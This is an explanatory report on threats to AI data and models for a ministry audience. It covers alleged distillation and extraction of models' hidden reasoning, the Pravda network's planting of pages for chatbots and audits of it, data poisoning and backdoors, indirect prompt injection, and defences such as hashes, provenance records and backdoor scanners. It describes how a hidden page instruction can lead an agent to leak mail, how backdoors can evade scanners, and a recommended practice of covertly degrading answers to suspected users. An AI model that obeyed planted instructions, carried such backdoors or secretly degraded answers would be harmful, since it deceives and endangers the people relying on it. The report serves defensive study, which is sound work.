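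The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

Much of the evidence lists which models each company copied and for what purpose. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into believing that it was a MiniMax product. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say that the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, pooled subscriptions among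 employees, and prompted models to narrate their hidden reasoning. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The dates in the agencies' section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, when few of the listed models existed apart from the earlier GPT-4 models. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and a longer period, but the passage cannot be right as written. The error affects their argument that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the report on the first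 V3, published in December 2024, before most of the listed models existed.

The agencies write that the Chinese state was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them.

In the largest case, Anthropic's September report attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over nine times the total for all three companies in February. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which could pass for a busy programming agent. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it also has the server logs that record the traffic.

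### Altered answers and other countermeasures

The agencies advise American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, to share intelligence with each other and with cloud providers, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the alterations include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and changes in style. The agencies also advise companies not to tell suspected distillers about the changes, because they would switch accounts, but to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

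This amounts to mild manipulation of someone else's training data. The examples are meant to make the answers less useful, not false, unlike the poisoning that Estonia complained of at the UN. But a company that can secretly give a distiller weaker answers could also give it wrong ones. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers, with no way of knowing.

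Companies report rapid progress with other methods. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that the company has cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. 许 reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract its models' reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

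A low average success rate doesn't stop an attacker who can try many techniques. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on those that worked. At a success rate of 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes, so the defence depends on how quickly the company spots and blocks the successful ones.

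### The Chinese response

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's government responded the next day. A spokesperson for its Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It accused the US government of using security agencies to protect a monopoly, objected to the geographic restrictions in American user agreements, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies.

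The foreign ministry instead credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. China had already answered similar accusations about Kimi K3, released in July. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the commerce ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. These positions are compatible, but the claim that distillation is widespread is much easier to defend.

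The comparison with American companies is only partly fair. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for others to use, though licences differ. The American companies sell access on terms that forbid distillation and exclude customers in China. However, American companies also distil each other's closed models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

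### Breach of contract or intrusion

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), which cites Musk's testimony, argues against calling distillation theft. It points out that a distiller never enters the developer's systems or sees the weights or source code. It then considers what American law might protect as property. Copyright does not fit, because an AI system cannot be an author and the distiller does not copy the software. Distillation does not by itself use a patented method. Ordinary answers are not secret, as trade secret law requires, because anyone with an account can get them.

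Distillers often break a company's terms of service, but Sokhansanj argues that this is generally not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, since the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in 2021. The act may apply, however, if the company cuts a distiller off and the distiller returns under a false name or with somebody else's password. He cites an appeals court that upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records.

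In July, Sokhansanj advised pursuing illegitimate access instead of creating new rights over what models write. Anthropic's September report supports that advice, since it describes accounts opened with stolen credit cards and access keys stolen from legitimate customers, which is clearly fraud. But the report weakens another part of his argument. He accepted that the trade-secret case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they did. Anthropic now reports that some attempts to extract reasoning succeeded. Still, not every such transcript is a secret. Alibaba's prompts made Claude write out its reasoning within the answer, and a model that does so may be composing a new explanation instead of revealing its hidden reasoning.

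He also doubts that distillation explains China's progress. In February, Anthropic reported 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total, although its models were among China's strongest. These figures are hard to reconcile with the agencies' "critical core" claim, at least for DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek took far more from other American companies or by routes that Anthropic did not detect.

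### Training data that leaks from the model

Models memorise some of their training data, especially passages that occur many times. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. About 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, some with names, phone numbers and addresses.

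Training a model to act as an assistant hides memorised training data without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to produce other text instead, some of it copied verbatim from its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they report extracting more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200. OpenAI has since blocked that prompt.

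If a foreign ministry fine-tunes a model on its diplomatic cables and shares the model with the trade ministry, it may be sharing the cables too. Someone who types the standard heading of a cable and lets the model continue could get back passages from real cables.

### Breaches and resold conversations

Developers also buy data from outside suppliers, which hold examples, grading instructions and personal details of the people who write them. The instructions can be as revealing as the examples, because they describe what a developer wants its next model to do. One supplier often serves several competing developers, so a single breach can expose data from all of them.

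In spring 2026 Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI companies, confirmed a security incident and traced it to a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to language models. This kind of attack can also alter a model, but here the danger was the loss of data.

Conversations with chatbots are also training data, and distillation has created a market for them. Anthropic reports that proxy services often save their customers' exchanges with American models without consent and sell them to laboratories. It also accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding Claude their users' conversations with their own models and training on Claude's replies. The users' conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, and some came from multinational companies and "state-affiliated actors".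 Many had reached the laboratories through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, which pass a user's request to one of many models. An official who drafts a sensitive note through such a service may not know which company's model answers or who keeps a copy of the note.

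## Planting material for models to read

Someone without the access needed to steal a model may still be able to influence it just by publishing a website, because developers gather training text from the open web and chatbots search the web for answers.

### What one planted page can do

Suppose somebody publishes a false report that Varenholm, an imaginary port, has closed to foreign ships after a chemical leak. A chatbot picks its answer y to a question q from a probability distribution:

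p( y | q, d; w )

Here d is any text the system fetches to help with the question, and w stands for the weights. The planted page can affect either.

A planted story affects a model's weights if a developer trains on it, a process called absorption. For example, a publisher might post a story that the harbour at Varenholm is closed. A crawler copies the page, the text gets through the developer's filters, and the page becomes one training example among billions. When somebody asks about Varenholm months later, the model answers from memory, without a source, that the harbour is closed. One copy would probably have no effect, so the publisher posts the story on many sites. Deleting the pages does not remove the story from a model that has already learned it.

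Retrieval adds a planted page to the model's input without changing its weights. For example, an analyst at the foreign ministry might ask a chatbot with web search whether ships can use the harbour. The search finds the planted page and perhaps little else, and the model summarises it. The attack can work within hours of publication and on any model that uses the same search engine, but it stops working once the page disappears from the search results. The analyst also gets a link to the page and can judge the source.

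Indirect prompt injection also works through a planted page, such as a report about a harbour, but here the attacker adds a passage meant for AI systems, perhaps in white letters on a white background. An agent that reads the page while preparing a travel briefing for an analyst may treat the passage as an instruction from its user. If the agent can open the analyst's mailbox, it might forward messages to a stranger. The attack can work even if the report itself is entirely true.

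### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites in dozens of languages, aimed at 49 countries. The network started in April 2022. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 and traced its administration to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year.

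Hardly anyone reads the network's articles. One English-language site had 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the articles were probably written for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a contractor paid by the article would also produce millions of pages that few people read.

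Better evidence of intent comes from another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under American, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents from 2023 to 2026. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, the documents describe plans for imitation encyclopedias, news sites and fake think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A German project was to have about 200,000 pages. For an Armenian project, at least three Wikipedia-style sites went online before the hosting company blocked them. The documents show that the agency wanted to influence chatbots, but they do not establish whether it succeeded.

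### Two audits with very different results

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. Seven months later *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, put the figure at 5%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
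|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as a failure | Repeats the claim, even with a note of caution | Confirms the claim |
| Failures | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers with links to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8% |

The audits differ much less on links than on falsehoods, so most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers questioned the chatbots and scored the answers. NewsGuard presented each claim in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign" request for misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. Two-thirds of its answers came from prompts that pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. If chatbots had repeated the falsehood in only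 5% of answers to the innocent questions, they would have had to repeat it in about 48% of answers to the other prompts to produce NewsGuard's total. That is quite possible, but NewsGuard did not break down its results by prompt style.

Two studies tested the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but worded their questions differently. NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda sites in the responses.

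Timing may also have mattered, because by 22 April NewsGuard's report had been online for nearly seven weeks, and a chatbot that searched for one of these claims could find the rebuttal. NewsGuard also tested several smaller companies' chatbots that the later study left out.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for grouping answers that endorse a claim with answers that flag it as doubtful. Their own study, which they call preliminary, collected 416 answers by putting the same 13 questions to each of four chatbots eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern. Three of the chatbots seldom changed their answers, so the 416 answers are closer to 52 independent observations, one for each pairing of a question and a chatbot.

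Some of the study's figures weaken the case against Pravda. Of the 21 answers that confirmed a falsehood, 14 came from Google's Gemini, which never linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, and most of the answers containing them warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so counting links is a poor way to find out why a chatbot is wrong.

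NewsGuard showed that ordinary commercial chatbots picked up the Pravda network's pages and repeated their claims outside the laboratory. But it overstates its findings when it says that 3.6 million propaganda articles are "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, because the chatbots it tested cited 92 different articles.

### Questions that nobody else has answered

In the later study, only some kinds of question produced links to Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. The five questions adapted from NewsGuard produced 14 links in 160 answers. Another five, about details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 links.

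The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When a chatbot relies on search results to answer a question about an obscure falsehood, it may find only material from the people who spread it. In the researchers' view, the main problem is a shortage of good information, and Russian manipulation matters less. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have turned up for all sorts of questions.

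That test is weak because a search engine normally ranks a large news agency above an unknown site, so flooding the web could work only where the agency has written nothing. The pattern therefore fits both explanations. A better argument is that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, while a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. Even so, a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without aiming at them.

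People who invent an event can also create a data void, because newspapers rarely report that something did not happen. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives an example. Russian state-aligned sites reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not, and no mainstream outlet covered the story. When GDI asked the model Mistral Large about the capture, it replied that Russia had taken the village. When GDI repeated the question, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence to treating the capture as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

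### Measurements from 2026

GDI built all its questions from such voids. Mistral and Claude each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their answers, including answers that attributed the claim or cast doubt on it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (about a third of all its answers), and Claude in 28% (about a fifth).

The largest study had a much more reassuring result. Greene and Shapiro (2026) summarise it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, based on their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, put them to five leading models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with a Kremlin narrative even when the question was about one, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.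 More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

The think tank Demos found more cause for concern when it tested five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned body set up by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers backed or amplified the claims, while another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from. In one answer, Mistral's model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. Demos calls the technique "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of fetched documents.

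The user's language also affects which sources AI applications cite. Researchers at NATO's centre for strategic communications in Riga asked four applications 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election in October 2026. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that, of the 18,263 answers, those given to Russian speakers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced almost nine times as often as those given to Latvian speakers.

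| | Questions about | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and Ukraine news | Agreement with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| Demos (as reported by InternetUA) | Claims by one sanctioned body | Support for the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Any repetition of the claim | 70% and 71% |
| NATO centre (as reported by Propastop) | The Latvian election | A link to a hostile state's source | 4% in Latvian, 9.8% in English, 34.6% in Russian |

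These results can all be right. Suppose one question in a hundred falls into a void where a model repeats the falsehood 70% of the time, and the other 99 go wrong 1% of the time. The overall rate is then

0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

That is a small problem for the general public. A low average protects a foreign ministry less, because its analysts ask about minor officials, small ports and villages near a front line, often on the day something is supposed to have happened there.

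An answer can link to a state outlet and still be accurate, since a user who asks what Moscow thinks of a Latvian party needs a Russian source. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, reports that major chatbots cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts, but this finding depends heavily on how one defines propaganda. The report also offers a plausible cause that doesn't involve grooming. Quality newspapers often charge readers or block AI crawlers, while the state media of Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free.

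Judging by links can also understate the problem. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders examined 2,183 search results in nine languages. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported Russian narratives, because such documents also appear on mainstream sites.

### What has reached the training data

All these audits tested chatbots in ordinary use, usually with web search, so they reveal little about what models absorb from their training data. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, studied this by looking for propaganda in Common Crawl. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the about two billion pages Common Crawl collects each month, but far more than the 250 documents that planted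 a simple backdoor in laboratory models. However, those 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while Pravda's pages cover many different stories.

DFRLab then tested for memorised text. It gave Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

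Other propaganda was less successful. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a separate Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of it. Many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, show their text only after a browser runs a script. The crawler does not run scripts, so it saved those pages empty. Success at this stage seems to depend partly on luck and on how the pages are built.

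Most of Pravda's articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ended, so DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them. DFRLab's prediction that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers goes beyond its evidence. A model that can complete an RT article from its first sentence may still produce answers that contradict the article's claims when users ask about them.

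There is better evidence that state media in general can change what models say. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a *Nature* paper that examined this, mainly for China. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* sets out one experiment, in which the team trained an older Llama model further on scripted state news, other state-controlled news and ordinary web text, and compared how favourable its answers became. Chinese newspapers write for Chinese readers, so a government can influence foreign models this way without trying to.

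Some developers now remove the material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data, which they believed no one had done before. Excluding the sites does not remove every copy of their claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* identifies Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda pages as sources, and nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia.

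### Activists who want to spoil the data

Some opponents of AI plant bad data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement whose members want to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Since 2024, artists have been able to use Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool that changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that teach an image generator the wrong thing. Its developers reported that fewer than a hundred altered pictures could spoil what a generator draws for a particular word.

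That was a laboratory result. The effect on commercial models is hard to establish because the companies do not publish their training data, and a model can become slightly worse for many reasons.

Activists are unlikely to get enough nonsense text into a training set to make a model worse in general. If 10,000 volunteers each published 100 pages of 1,000 tokens, they would produce a billion tokens. If 5.5% of those got through the filters, as in Graf and colleagues' experiment with planted comments, 55 million would remain. That is 0.0005% of a training set of 11 trillion tokens, much less than they would need. Volunteers who all used the same trigger could plant a backdoor with far less text, but they would have to agree on the trigger, and a developer who learned of it could search for it.

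A campaign may also harm models it did not target. DFRLab notes that small developers and makers of open models rely more on public web archives and tend to filter them less. A campaign aimed at ChatGPT and Gemini could therefore do more damage to a university's model than to either of them.

### Text that a model obeys

Indirect prompt injection needs neither a data void nor a training run. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains it with a recruitment system. A model scores job applications, and one candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it. The candidate's only access to the system is through submitting the CV.

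Many engineers compare this with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the fetched text as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions on the page.

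David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He advises organisations to treat it as a permanent risk and to keep language models out of systems where that risk is unacceptable.

How often an attack works depends on the model, on what the agent is doing and on how many attempts the attacker gets. The twelvefold gap between DeepSeek's agents and American ones in the US government's 2025 tests gives no success rate for either group, and newer models have since replaced both. As with attempts to extract hidden reasoning, even a low rate may be enough for an attacker. If an attempt succeeds once in 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

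1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

An attacker can get 100 attempts from a single web page if 100 agents read it.

David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection attacks on systems that use generative AI, though these reports are not evidence of widespread damage. In December 2025 he warned of future harm by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, which led to a decade of break-ins because companies put databases behind their websites before they had learned to protect them. Companies are now building language models into most of their software, he warned. For the ministry, the danger grows with what its agents are allowed to do. An assistant that can only summarise web pages might mislead the analyst about Varenholm, while one that can also read and send mail could give away the ministry's correspondence.

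## How data and models can be protected, and where protection fails

Developers can control what happens to data between collection and training, though they cannot stop strangers from publishing false web pages. Their customers can check a model before relying on it. It is fairly easy to show that a file has not changed since someone approved it, but much harder to show that it should have been approved.

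### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the file changes about half of those bits. Finding a second file with the same hash should take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

When the foreign ministry's engineers download a collection of attack traffic, they can compute its hash and compare it with the hash its creators published. If the two match, nobody altered the file on the way. They should get the published hash from somewhere other than the download server, because an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace a hash stored there too.

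A matching hash does not show that the data was sound when the compiler hashed it. If someone slips 50 false records into the data on Monday and the compiler computes the hash on Tuesday, every later check will succeed. The hashes that now protect several image data sets have the same limit, and the hash of a Wikipedia snapshot would not expose a malicious edit made a few minutes before the snapshot.

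Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. If a website compresses a listed photograph to save space, the hash no longer matches and a careful user has to discard the photograph.

### Signed records of where data came from

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer keeps a private key sk and publishes a matching public key. For a data set D with hash H(D), the signer computes

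s = Sign( sk, H(D) )

Anyone with the public key can check that the signature s belongs to the data D, and nobody without the secret key sk should be able to produce a signature that passes this check.

A provenance record is a chain of signed statements. The ministry's network team signs the hash of the raw log for March, the date, and the sensor that captured it. The analysts sign the hash of the labelled version and name the raw log they started from, and the engineers do the same after removing duplicates. Each statement includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can drop a step unnoticed.

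Provenance records are most useful after an incident. If a ministry learns in June that an intruder had an analyst's password throughout March, it can use them to find every data record that went through that analyst's account and every model trained on that data. Without them, it would have to suspect all its data and models. In *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) say that a model's trustworthiness depends partly on the lineage and integrity of its data, and they want audits to cover the whole life of the training data.

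But a signature only identifies who vouches for the data. The harmless connections that poisoned the toy detector earlier would have a perfect provenance record, since the ministry's own sensor captured them and honest analysts labelled them correctly. Hardly anyone signs web pages. A crawler can record a page's address and the time, but a developer would learn little from an unknown blogger's signature even if there were one.

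### How many documents a filter has to catch

Since a good record of origin does not make data sound, developers also inspect the content. One family of methods uses a model trained on the suspect data. Each record i produces a list of numbers rᵢ inside the model. The method subtracts the average list r̄, finds the direction v in which the lists vary most, and scores each record:

( (rᵢ − r̄) · v )²

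Poisoned records often share a feature that ordinary ones lack, so they tend to score high along the direction of greatest variation. The team removes the top-scoring few per cent and retrains the model. This can work when poisoned records make up a noticeable share of the data. With 250 poisoned documents among a billion, that direction will almost certainly reflect something else, such as the language of the text.

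Filtering is generally difficult because a successful attack needs so few documents. A filter would have to catch about 150 of the 250 poisoned documents to leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed. If it also discarded 1% of the clean documents, it would remove ten million. Developers may accept that loss, because their quality filters already discard far more. But an attacker who expects to lose 60% of the poisoned documents can publish 625 so that 250 remain.

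Some poisoned data contains very little that a filter can detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested eleven data-level defences against a fine-tuning attack, and none reliably stopped it, even when the defender knew how the attack worked. They recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the finished model, though their own audits caught the attack only some of the time.

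### Signatures, file formats and lists of parts

A developer can sign a file of weights, as with a data set. If an intruder replaces the file on a sharing platform, the signature no longer matches. Signatures are less help against look-alikes, because someone who uploads a doctored model under a name one letter away from the original can validly sign it with their own key. The ministry therefore has to know in advance whose key to expect. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, so whoever does this has to sign the new version and state which model it came from. Signatures also do not protect against a dishonest supplier, who can sign a backdoored model with a genuine key.

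Safe file formats such as SafeTensors prevent attackers from hiding programs in model files, but not from planting backdoors in the weights. For files in other formats, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners as part of the first line of defence against hidden programs.

An AI bill of materials lists a system's base model, adapters, data sets and software packages, with their versions, suppliers and hashes. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and data sets. The list helps an organisation find compromised components after an attack, though it does not prevent attacks by itself. When the supplier Mercor traced its breach to a tampered version of LiteLLM, an organisation with a complete list could have checked in minutes whether it was running that version. The list's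 usefulness depends on the supplier's honesty and effort, since an entry such as "web crawl, 2025" does not show which pages the data set contains.

### Checking the machine

All of these checks apply to a file on disk, but the attacks Eclypsium demonstrated change the copy in memory. Hardware attestation covers part of that gap. Some processors contain a private key installed by the manufacturer. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of firmware and software before running it, and the processor signs the hashes with its key. The ministry compares them with the hashes it expects, and withholds the key that decrypts the weights unless the hashes match.

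Attestation can expose replaced firmware by checking hashes of what the machine loaded. It can miss an intruder who later exploits a bug in genuine firmware, because the hashes do not cover what happens after loading. Processors built for confidential computing also encrypt the data in memory, which makes later changes harder, but a ministry using them still has to trust the manufacturer. Attestation also does not reveal a backdoor that was in the model when it arrived, because it only confirms that the same model is running.

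### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A customer who did not see a model's training has to examine the finished model for backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on how to do this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two approaches the programme settled on. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the examiner has clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power and did better as the models grew.

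Microsoft researchers have since built a scanner that narrows the search for triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate text 510 times with different settings. It collects strings that recur in the output, then tests pieces of them as triggers. A real trigger tends to have three effects: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's next words become unusually predictable, and its answer departs from the usual one. The scanner then puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions to check whether any determines the model's answers.

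*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors by comparing how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) studies a method that doesn't require access to the weights. The method feeds each of the model's answers back in as the next prompt and checks whether a trigger appears.

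| | Needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors with a fixed response | The weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The weights and clean models for comparison | Every backdoored model | 2 of 6 clean models; 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | Only the model's answers | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models |

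No false alarms on 13 models is a good result, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it. Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a burden for a platform. If ten of the 105,000 models uploaded in six weeks had backdoors, a scanner with that rate and Microsoft's detection rate would find about nine of them and raise some 1,050 false alarms. A ministry that vets five models a year could easily manage the same false alarm rate.

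Both of the weight-based detector's false alarms came from clean models trained with a quarter of the usual step size, so the detector had partly learned to recognise one training recipe. Rescaling the changes in the weights solved the problem in that test, but a customer seldom knows a supplier's recipe and cannot be sure that other differences in training will be as easy to correct.

The method that uses only a model's answers reveals a backdoor in only 2.16% of rounds, but each round takes little compute. If the rounds were independent, a hundred rounds would reveal a backdoor 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean model about 16% of the time. They are probably not independent, since the rate was 7% for one model, Qwen-3, and therefore lower for others.

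### Backdoors that scanners miss

All 41 models in Microsoft's main test responded to the trigger with the same hostile sentence. Microsoft also built six models that wrote insecure code when given a trigger, and the scanner caught five. It detected one of those five through a string that did not resemble the real trigger. Microsoft advises using the scanner as one component among several. The largest model it tested had 14 billion weights, and TrojAI did not test models beyond about seven billion.

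Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely, only one of 512 texts had anything to do with the backdoor. This tests the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the whole procedure, but it suggests that there may be no telltale string for the scanner to collect. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoors did, worked out such triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

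An attacker can also try to evade scanners with a backdoor that works less often. In the standard test, where each trigger worked more than 95% of the time, TrojAI's four best detectors for language models ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. On a small set of models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst performed close to chance. Weaker backdoors don't always make detection harder, since they made little difference in an earlier test on question-answering models. Still, a shift as small as the one CrowdStrike measured in DeepSeek's code would very likely escape the scanners in the table.

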